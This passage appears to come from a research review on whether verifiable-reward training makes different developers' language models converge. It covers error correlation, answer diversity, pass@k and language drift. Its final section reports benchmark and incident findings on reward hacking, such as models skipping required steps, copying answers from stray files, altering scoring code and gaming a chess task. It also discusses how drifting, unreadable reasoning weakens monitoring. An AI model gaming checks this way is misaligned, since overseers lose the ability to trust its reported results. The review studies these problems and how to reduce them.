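The claim in the paper's title is based on a further test of models at successive stages of post-training. The table shows the correlation between copies of the same Tülu 3 model at each stage.

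| Tülu 3 model | After SFT | After preference training | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | Not tested |

Preference training with DPO raised the correlation considerably. In a second pair of models, which differed only in whether they were trained with DPO, the correlation rose even more, from 0.18 to 0.64, although the model without DPO performed barely better than chance. RLVR added 0.03, which is within the margin of error.

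However, a correlation between copies mainly measures how consistently one model answers. If a model had a 60% chance of getting each question right, its copies' errors would be unrelated. A model that always got the same 60% of questions right would be equally accurate, but its copies' errors would match perfectly. Begin and colleagues found that making Llama's answers more random lowered the correlation between its copies from 0.85 to 0.54, with almost no change in accuracy.

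The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. It shows that preference training made copies of one model fail together more often, which is a problem for anyone who asks the same model ten times and takes the most common answer. It does not show that preference training made different developers' models more alike, because the comparison across developers used only finished models. Testing that would require measuring the correlation between two developers' models before and after preference training to see whether it rose.

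The small effect of RLVR also applies only to this case. Tülu 3's RLVR stage was short, and preference training had already made the copies so consistent that they could not become much more so.

### Answers that can't be wrong

Many requests have no correct answer, and models can become alike on these without making errors. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers from each. Their main results cover 25 of the models. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were, with a score of 1 for identical lists.

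Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were near the top at 0.81, and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected to that last comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and usually a tone, so they will be far more similar than answers to unrelated requests, whoever writes them. The fairer comparison is between answers to one request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Schaeffer's team found that such pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data typically have similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20%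 to 32% of them exceed 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

Some excess similarity remains, since 61% of answer pairs in one of the original tests scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs of different ideas. But each pair came from a single model answering repeatedly, so this is evidence that individual models repeat themselves. The evidence that different developers' models resemble each other is weaker, because the lowest cross-model average, 0.71, is about what pairs of different ideas score, and only the higher averages clearly exceed that. Jiang and colleagues now describe their random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

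Despite their criticism, Schaeffer and colleagues also found that models gave similar answers. When they asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, versus 90.2% in the original study. The two studies used different kinds of models and slightly different prompts, so the lower figure is not evidence that answers became more varied over time.

People might favor rivers too, but nobody has measured how often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

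### One-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to be answered in one word, and repeated each request eight times. Two one-word answers either match or they don't, so comparing them requires no embeddings or similarity threshold. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked simply to pick a word.

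Parikh scores each model by its surprisal, which is low when it gives the same answers as other models. For one answer, the score is

surprisal = −log₂(share of other models' answers that are the same)

An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models' answers match it, 2 bits if a quarter do, and about 6.6 bits if 1% do. A small correction prevents an infinite score for an answer that no other model gave. A model's score is the average across all its answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30.

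Parikh also made an imperfect comparison with people, using examples that American students had listed for 20 categories around 2004 and counting only the first one each student wrote. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Students said "oak" 31% of the time.

Parikh also followed six developers' models from release to release. In the table, a falling score means a developer's models gave more common answers.

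| Developer's models | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.06 (GPT-3.5) | 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Gemini | 2.11 (2.5 Pro) | 1.13 (3.6 Flash) |
| Grok | 1.82 (4.20) | 1.17 (4.5) |
| Qwen | 1.98 (2.5-72B) | 1.20 to 1.57 (Qwen 3 models) |
| Claude, up to Opus 4.5 | 2.29 (3 Haiku) | 1.00 (Opus 4.5) |
| Claude, after Opus 4.5 | 1.00 (Opus 4.5) | 1.98 (Sonnet 5.5) |
| DeepSeek | 1.61 (V3-0324) | 1.81 (V4-Pro) |

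Across all six, later releases gave more common answers, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and score. But some of these sequences start with a large model and end with a small one. When Parikh compared models only within the same size class, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. The trend still held within the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models taken separately.

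Claude is the clearest exception. Its models became steadily more conventional up to Opus 4.5, but several fifth-generation models were less conventional again. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76, and all eight times it named gouda when asked for a cheese and mango when asked for a fruit. The reversal is uneven, since Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.19 and Fable 5.1 scored 1.30. Parikh does not explain it, but a developer can evidently make its models less conventional while still releasing reasoning models.

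DeepSeek's V3.2 departed even further from the common answers, with a score of 3.23. DeepSeek made it from the same base model as V3-0324, using further training and a new RL recipe. The later V4 models moved most of the way back toward the common answers. The gap between V3.2 and V3-0324 narrowed when Parikh removed the randomness from the models' answers, so DeepSeek's changes had mostly made the model less consistent. Begin and colleagues found the opposite for preference training, which suggests that the details of post-training matter more than whether it includes RL.

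Parikh tested 25 models that can answer with or without a chain of thought. The average score was 1.54 with reasoning and 2.10 without, and 22 of the 25 models gave more common answers when they reasoned. When asked to name a tree, a model may use its reasoning to work out which tree people would expect. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so differences in scale or training data can't explain the result. But the comparison also can't show what RLVR did to those weights, since the models had already been trained. In a separate analysis of open models, Parikh places most of the move toward common answers at the SFT stage.

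Agreement of this kind also differs from shared failure, because a model that answers "oak" every time has made no mistake. The agreement becomes a problem when people want variety. When asked for an unusual fruit, 44 models named only 12 different fruits between them, and 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

### Common strengths and weaknesses

Models can also be alike in what they do well. Progress sped up in mathematics and programming, as one would expect if developers relied on checkable rewards. But it did not speed up on the coding test WeirdML, whose answers are also checkable. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent RL at WeirdML's restricted conditions. If so, models may share strengths in the particular settings their developers chose for training, rather than a general advantage on anything a program can check.

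Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work, including research planning, data analysis and graphic design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting 65% of the standards a human employee would have to meet. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that called for judgement.

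The particular mistakes varied. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low in one experiment that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's house style. Because the tasks were different, Hong and colleagues' examples don't show whether either model would have avoided the other's mistake.

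A second round in November 2026 covered six models, including newer versions of both leaders, and none met the employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes weaknesses the models shared. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own work to better work by people. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ a great deal on work that is harder to grade.

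Released models also differ on checkable work, though by less than on other work. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, a record at the time, but its 164 on the software engineering index was behind Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

RLVR may explain the models' common profile, because it improves models where answers are easy to check. But the profile could also have arisen because open-ended work is harder to teach by any method and developers had commercial reasons to concentrate on programming. Epoch AI's workplace tests included no comparable models without RLVR. The weaknesses they found may predate RLVR and have improved more slowly than everything else.

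### Attributing the likeness to RLVR

These comparisons show that different developers' models shared wrong answers before reasoning models became common, but not whether RLVR increased that sharing. None of the studies compares how often pairs of models from before and after o1, matched for accuracy, give the same wrong answers. The Census comes closest to tracking change over time, but it measures conventional answers, not errors, and its results since 2024 show both increases and decreases.

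Even a well-matched comparison of 2024 and 2026 models would make it hard to isolate the effect of RLVR. Over those two years developers built larger base models and collected newer text, some of it generated by other models. They also changed their preference training, trained more on other models' outputs and let models reason for longer. Any of these changes could make models more alike, and greater accuracy alone would probably raise the share of errors they have in common.

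A better, narrower comparison would use two developers that each released an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model built on the same base model. If the two reasoning models shared more wrong answers than the two chat models, after adjusting for accuracy and question difficulty, the increase could not be due to a change of base model or to the base model's original training text. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 could be one of the two pairs. But R1's training included other stages besides RLVR, so a difference between V3 and R1 would still reflect the whole training process, not only the verifier.

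## Training experiments: what the verifiable-reward stage itself changes

Some developers publish versions of their model saved after each stage of post-training. Anyone can then ask the same model the same questions before and after RLVR, which comparisons of finished models don't allow. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, has published these versions for Tülu 3 and a newer family, OLMo 3. In both, RLVR did little to make open-ended answers more alike. It had a larger effect on mathematics, where models gave correct answers more often but usually used a narrower range of methods. Researchers disagree about whether the models also lost the ability to solve some problems.

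### Open-ended answers after each stage

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) reused Jiang and colleagues' 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from four models at three stages. They converted the answers into embeddings and averaged the similarity between each model's answers to the same request.

| Model | After SFT | After preference training | After RLVR |
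|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

RLVR changed the average by no more than 0.009 in any model. It also barely changed which requests drew the most similar answers, since these were nearly the same after SFT and at the end of training.

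Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT had already established the convergence, which describes OLMo 3 better than Tülu 3. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72 on this kind of similarity measure, and the Tülu models scored only 0.71 and 0.73 after SFT. Preference training then added 0.10 and 0.09, so it produced most of Tülu's similarity above that range. Begin and colleagues also saw errors become more correlated between copies of a Tülu model during preference training.

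RLVR made the OLMo models' phrasing and formatting more alike but left their ideas about as similar as before. In the smaller OLMo model, Self-BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, rose from 0.480 to 0.525 during RLVR, about four times its rise during preference training. The larger OLMo model also changed more during RLVR than during preference training, but the Tülu models did not.

These figures compare each model only with itself. Parikh's One-Word Census compared models at each training stage with other developers' finished models, which is better evidence about convergence between companies. He gave his 96 one-word requests to three sets of checkpoints, 20 times each, and scored the answers against those of his 105 models, with lower scores for more common answers.

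| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

The RL stage moved the OLMo models slightly toward other developers' answers and moved Tülu slightly away from them. SFT had by far the largest effect, but part of that effect comes from teaching a base model to answer questions at all.

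Some researchers locate the change at a stage other than SFT. Parikh cites a paper by Liu that attributes the sameness of a single model's answers to preference optimization, and work by Karouzos and colleagues that traces where diversity disappears in post-training. The studies measure different things, so they needn't agree on one stage.

Preference training can also narrow the opinions a model expresses. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) trained models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. With SFT, DPO and RLHF, the trained side became the default, and the models got worse at answering from the other side when told to. In most failures, they could no longer recognize which answer belonged to that side. The paper did not test RLVR. There is less reason to expect this effect from RLVR, because a program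 that checks sums doesn't favor either side, but RLVR could still weaken these abilities as a by-product.

### Common answers in the base model

Fortier and colleagues tested whether SFT created the common answers or brought out preferences that the base model already had. They trained the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model the format of saying a topic "is a" something else, but covered none of the five test topics. The trained model still clearly favored certain metaphors for four of the five, including a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia.

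The researchers then repeated the training with one extra metaphor for each test topic. When the extra metaphor used the model's existing favorite, that favorite's average share of the answers rose from 39% to 69%. When it used food instead, as in "Time is a sandwich", the model didn't learn it, and the old favorites still made up 32% of the answers.

Fortier and colleagues take this as evidence that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one. That is a little too strong, because the model did learn the sandwich once the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Commercial SFT datasets are also far larger, with more opportunity for repetition. Still, the model needed several examples to learn an unfamiliar comparison and only one to strengthen an existing favorite.

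The same preferences appeared in base models without any post-training. When the researchers gave Llama's base model the start of a sentence about time, its comparisons ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence, as a chatbot might, 87% of the comparisons were to a river. The table shows the most common comparison from three developers' base models under that prompt.

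| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

All three models had the same favorite for doubt and for language before any SFT, RLHF or RLVR, so a shared post-training method can't explain that agreement. Other companies' post-training might have contributed indirectly, because base models now learn from web text that includes chatbots' answers. Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 settled on its favorites with less prompting because it had seen more such text.

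Post-training can also change which answer is most common. OLMo's base model most often compared time to a thief, but the researchers' sample answers from OLMo and Tülu all compare it to a river. The sample has only twelve answers, one from each of four models at each of three stages, which is too few to measure how often this happens. The answers do suggest that a base model can have several common answers and that SFT helps select one.

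Parikh also took about six of the other models' most frequent answers in each category and checked which one the base model assigned the highest probability. It was the overall favorite in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. SFT didn't raise that share, but it did seem to add at least one common answer. When asked to pick any word, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave "serendipity" in 199 attempts. The rate rose to 14% after SFT, then fell to 7% after preference training and 2% after RL.

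### The pass@k dispute

Mathematics problems have correct answers, so researchers can ask whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve already. They compare the base and trained models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

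pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The following example has two problems.

| | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt, harder problem | 0.02 | 0 |
| Chance per attempt, easier problem | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Mean pass@1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Mean pass@256 | About 1.0 | 0.5 |

With one attempt, the trained model does almost three times as well as the base model. The base model overtakes it at seven attempts, and with 256 attempts the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving the harder problem at least once, while the trained model never solves it. The trained model is therefore the better choice for a single answer, but the base model might be better for someone who can generate hundreds of answers and check them all.

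Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, repeatedly found this kind of crossover when they compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and problems involving images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the models they started from overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

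In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling. On a mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could solve, and it assigned fairly high probability to most of the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ways to reason.

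The choice of algorithm made little difference. The researchers trained one model with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and measured how far each version's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. On problems like those in training, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. The differences between GRPO variants that take up much of the technical reports therefore had little effect on what these models could do.

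A Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can evidently give a model methods it didn't have, whereas RLVR mostly selected among methods the model already had. If so, distillation is more likely than RLVR to spread one developer's methods of reasoning to another developer's model.

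### Why training loses some problems

GRPO's arithmetic explains part of the loss. With eight attempts per problem, the number Yue and colleagues used in training, the model has an 85% chance of getting the harder problem in the example wrong every time, and those attempts then have no effect on the model. On the easier problem, about 94% of groups contain both right and wrong answers and therefore do affect it.

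That alone would leave the harder problem neglected, but it wouldn't reduce the model's chance of solving it. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) attribute the reduction to "negative interference", in which learning to solve some problems makes correct solutions to others less likely. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that strengthens one method can weaken another. The researchers tracked correct solutions written by the base model and found that the model became less likely to produce them as training went on. After about 300 steps, the trained model's pass@256 fell below the base model's.

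In tests of two Qwen models and one Llama model on four sets of problems, GRPO lowered the score in 10 of 12 cases when the models had many attempts at each problem. The largest drop was Llama's on the 2025 AIME, from 48.2% to 25.3%.

The solutions a model still produces after RLVR also become more uniform. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with RLVR for 200 steps and counted short strings of symbols that recurred in at least half of its answers to a problem. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 for problems in the training set. It also rose for new problems, but less, from 840 to 3,476.

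This difference could help outsiders identify which problems a developer trained on. A detector based on unusually similar answers ranked a training problem above a new one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That isn't reliable enough to judge a single problem, but the detector might show whether two companies had trained on much of the same material if it were applied to a large collection of problems. Companies don't disclose this overlap in their technical reports.

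The narrowing isn't inevitable. Nguyen and colleagues trained other copies of their models only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for losing solutions that the base model could write. When given many attempts, these copies beat the base model in 9 of 12 cases, and their pass@1 was close to ordinary GRPO's. Both versions used the same verifier, so the choice of problems and the added penalty account for the difference.

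The usual KL penalty does little to preserve the base model's variety, because it mainly discourages the trained model from writing things the base model wouldn't. When Yue and colleagues added the penalty to GRPO, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. A developer that keeps the penalty, as DeepSeek did for R1, therefore doesn't necessarily preserve more variety than one that removes it.

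### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts lucky answers as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers, and with hundreds of attempts a model may reach the right one through bad reasoning. They therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct.

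They applied this stricter test to one of the models Yue and colleagues had used, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the DAPO recipe. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model now stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The trained model had only a small advantage on two easier sets and none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva didn't match the training, which used only math problems with whole-number answers.

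They also explain how RLVR could improve reasoning even though it checks only final answers. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.54, with a standard deviation of about 0.50. In a large group of answers, GRPO gives sound reasoning an average advantage of (0.90 − 0.54) / 0.50, or +0.72, and faulty reasoning (0.30 − 0.54) / 0.50, or −0.48, so sound reasoning becomes more common.

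The argument fails where faulty reasoning reaches the correct answer as often as sound reasoning does, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. When they repeated the DAPO training, nearly all answers to the easier training problems were correct after 180 steps, but a substantial share of the correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about luck and checked some solutions by hand. From a set of school mathematics problems, they took the ones each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. They also found the crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

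The samples checked by hand were small, but Wen and colleagues' method has a weakness too. They had too many solutions to read, so they used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. That model had learned from a DeepSeek reasoning model, so it might favor the tidy, explicit reasoning that RLVR produces and reject untidy solutions from a base model. The researchers reduced this risk, but did not remove it, by running the judge several times on each solution and checking some of its decisions on hard problems themselves.

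Both sides could be partly right. Lucky answers probably inflate the base model's score on the AIME, while the programming results suggest that some of the narrowing is real. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) review evidence for each view in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They cite ProRL, a project that trained for much longer, with periodic resets, and reported solutions that sampling from the base model didn't produce, with the largest gains where the base model had been weakest. They also warn that some reports give the trained model many attempts and the base model only one or a few, which makes RLVR look better than it is.

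Reasoning models also seldom decline to answer, according to Tu and colleagues. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 gave no answer to 480 and DeepSeek-R1 to only 81. A simple reason is that the usual reward is 0 for both "I don't know" and a wrong guess. R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both models attempted, at 34.6% against 27.5%. But if two developers' models stop declining the same difficult questions, they can both be wrong more often. RLVR may not be the only cause, because Qwen models trained only to imitate R1's solutions also stopped declining.

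### Separate runs that drift apart

Most of these experiments examine one training run at a time. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) compares several runs from the same base model, which shows more directly whether RLVR pushes models in a common direction.

They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models on school mathematics problems, five times with RLVR and five times with SFT. To test how readable the reasoning was, they cut each solution off partway and had another model guess the final answer without seeing the question. If it guessed well, it could presumably follow the reasoning. These guessing models included general chat models and the other runs of the same base model.

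Llama and Gemma runs trained with RLVR were harder for one another, and for outside models, to follow than runs trained with SFT. One Llama model, for example, mixed up the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. The differences remained when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. But for Qwen, RLVR runs were easier for one another to follow than SFT runs, and outside models followed both about equally well.

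Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. Before training, Qwen's base model could already solve many problems but kept writing more questions after its answer. Learning to stop accounted for about two-thirds of its improvement. Llama and Gemma had scored below 10%, so they had to learn more of the task itself. In every SFT run, the model learns to imitate the same written solutions, whereas in each RLVR run it can develop its own wording if that wording leads to correct answers.

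The experiment supports a limited version of the claim that RLVR makes models less alike. It compares RLVR with SFT on identical solutions, which should make runs unusually similar. It doesn't show that the RLVR runs differed more from each other than the base model's answers did before training. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the outside readers were three small models. Different wording also doesn't imply different answers, since two runs could produce explanations that are hard for each other to follow and still make the same mistake.

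Sullivan and Koller also prove that, in an idealized setting, limiting how far a model's language can drift limits the reward it can reach. The proof doesn't establish how much drift a practical task requires, and they haven't tested the result. If the limit matters in practice, developers will face pressure to accept reasoning that is harder to read, with each developer's models drifting in a different way.

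### How much of this is about Qwen

Qwen was the exception in the drift experiment, but most of the other experiments mainly studied Qwen models. Wen and colleagues relied on one Qwen model and its trained version. Zhang and colleagues did their stage-by-stage analysis on Qwen, and most of the models Yue and colleagues used were Qwen.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, reported that Qwen2.5-Math models improved greatly on mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or favored wrong answers, while Llama and OLMo models generally did not. The rewards carried no useful information about mathematics, so training must have brought out something the Qwen models could already do. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily credit the reward for a gain that almost any training would have produced.

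Nguyen and colleagues draw on another of that paper's findings, that Qwen2.5-Math solves problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. In their training run, the language method started out more accurate on the training problems and gradually replaced the code method. Code had been more accurate on Minerva, so the model got worse at problems where it had relied on code, a loss that could only occur in a base model that already used code.

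Claims that RLVR only brings out existing abilities may therefore partly reflect Qwen, whose earlier training covered a lot of mathematics. Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out that this training included some of the test problems. But the narrowing isn't limited to Qwen. Yue and colleagues also saw the crossover in a Llama model, and Nguyen and colleagues found that GRPO lowered Llama's scores on three of four tests when the model was allowed many attempts.

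### Narrower models and more similar models

A model can lose variety without becoming more like its competitors. Suppose two developers' models both compare time to a river 60% of the time and to a thief 40% of the time. Their answers match 52% of the time. If training makes both say "river" 95% of the time, their answers match about 90% of the time. If training instead makes one say "river" and the other "thief" 95% of the time, each loses just as much variety, but their answers match less than 10% of the time.

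If RLVR mainly strengthens what a base model already tends to do, whether it makes models more alike or pushes them apart depends on how much their base models already agree. The base models agreed on a shadow for doubt, so strengthening that preference would make them more alike, but they disagreed about nostalgia, where the same training could push them apart. Similarly, two models that start with the same preferred method of solving problems would probably both keep it and lose the ability to solve problems that need a different one.

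Of the studies that follow models through training, only Parikh's compares them with other developers' models. It found that during RL, some moved slightly closer to those models and others slightly further away. But it covers one-word answers, which the verifier was unlikely to affect. Nobody has checked whether, say, Qwen and Llama models lose the ability to solve the same math problems during RLVR. They might well, because problems that are hard for one base model tend to be hard for others, and GRPO learns least from the hardest ones. Any overlap would have to exceed what shared difficulty predicts before anyone could attribute it to the training method.

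### From small open models to frontier models

Most of these experiments are small because training is expensive. Wen and colleagues note that most RLVR research uses models with at most 32 billion parameters. When they repeated the DAPO training, it took more than two weeks on 32 specialized chips and reached about 44% accuracy, short of the 50% in the original report. Frontier developers train larger models for longer and on a wider range of tasks, including many that involve tool use over many steps.

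The finding that base models already share common answers probably carries over best to frontier models, since their developers also start from a base model trained on enormous amounts of human writing. The small effect of RLVR on open-ended answers is less likely to carry over, because Tülu 3's RLVR stage was brief. A developer that spends much more on RL could change its model more, as DeepSeek may have done with V3.2.

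The idea that RLVR can't take a model beyond its base is the riskiest to extend to frontier models. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. Frontier models have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and their base models seem very unlikely to have been able to do so within a few hundred attempts. This success doesn't prove that RLVR supplied the ability, because those systems use much more than RLVR, but it means we can't assume that a limit measured on small models in 2025 applies to them.

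Language drift, however, has already appeared in a frontier model. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's internal reasoning, from an evaluation by METR, that includes fragments such as "Ear illusions" and makes no sense to a human reader. No one knows whether different companies' models drift in different directions. If they do, one company's model would be a poor monitor of another's reasoning, even if both gave the same answers.

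## Tests and incidents: whether developers share the same failures

If training on verifiable rewards has given different developers' models the same failure, it is most likely reward hacking, because a verifier rewards a trick that passes its check as much as a real solution. Researchers have found reward hacking in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, but at very different rates. On one shared set of tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero took a forbidden shortcut in 13.9% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none.

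The early reports covered one or two models at a time. In 2025 METR reported reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and similar behavior in a preliminary evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, saw o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 game a chess task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) recounts that these reports showed the problem existed at several companies. They could not show where it was worst, because the evaluators used different tasks.

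### Thirteen models on the same tasks

Thaman gave 13 models the same office-like jobs, such as searching server logs or training a small predictive model. The models could run commands and edit files. Every job had an honest solution but also offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required step, copying the answer from a stray file or changing the code that measured the result. Fixed rules flagged runs that took a shortcut. When Thaman checked 100 runs by hand, the rules had wrongly flagged 3 of 50 and missed none of the other 50.

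| Developer | Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, harder tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 |
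| OpenAI | o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The samples are small. Thaman's design implies about 275 scored runs per model, so V3's 0.6% represents one or two runs and R1-Zero's 13.9% about 38. A score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. The gap between V3 and R1-Zero is far too large to be chance, but the samples are too small to rank V3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thaman also reports the gap between V3 and R1-Zero for each of the four kinds of job, but those figures are harder to accept. V3's rates there run from 0.4% to 0.8%, yet a single exploit among the 70 or so runs of one kind would give a rate of about 1.4%.

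V3 and R1-Zero share a base model, so comparing them gives the benchmark's best evidence that training matters. As Thaman acknowledges, the comparison doesn't isolate RLVR, because the models' entire post-training differs. R1-Zero also skipped SFT and preference training, so its high rate could come from RLVR, from the lack of those other stages, or from both. The released R1 had all three kinds of training and would have been a useful addition, but it wasn't among the 13 models tested.

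Thaman finds that at all four companies, the model more dependent on reasoning RL exploits more than the company's other model. OpenAI's models fit this pattern well, with exploit rates of 0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3. The Anthropic comparison is weaker. Thaman treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and Sonnet 4.5 as the one with broader safety training, but Sonnet 4.5 is newer and can also reason at length. A more natural interpretation is that Anthropic kept training reasoning models and greatly reduced the problem. Lower capability doesn't explain the reduction, since Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks, the highest share of any model, compared with 87.9% for o3.

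All 13 models exploited shortcuts more often in the harder versions, which kept the same shortcuts but took about twice as many steps to solve honestly. V3's rate rose too, so this sensitivity to difficulty doesn't require R1-Zero's kind of training. Chance could explain the rise in any one low-scoring model, but not a rise in all 13. Rates also jumped when Thaman chained five jobs together, the length at which the models first faced a check they couldn't run themselves.

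Thaman cut the average exploit rate across the group from 6.5% to 0.8% by hiding the stray files, protecting the measuring code and verifying each step. Task success stayed at about 83%. Much of this shared failure therefore depends on badly protected tests, which developers can fix without changing how they train.

Monitoring the models' reasoning would catch fewer exploits. Among models with visible reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was more efficient, and 28% came with none. If RLVR also makes reasoning less readable, as Sullivan and Koller argue, the share without a justification may grow.

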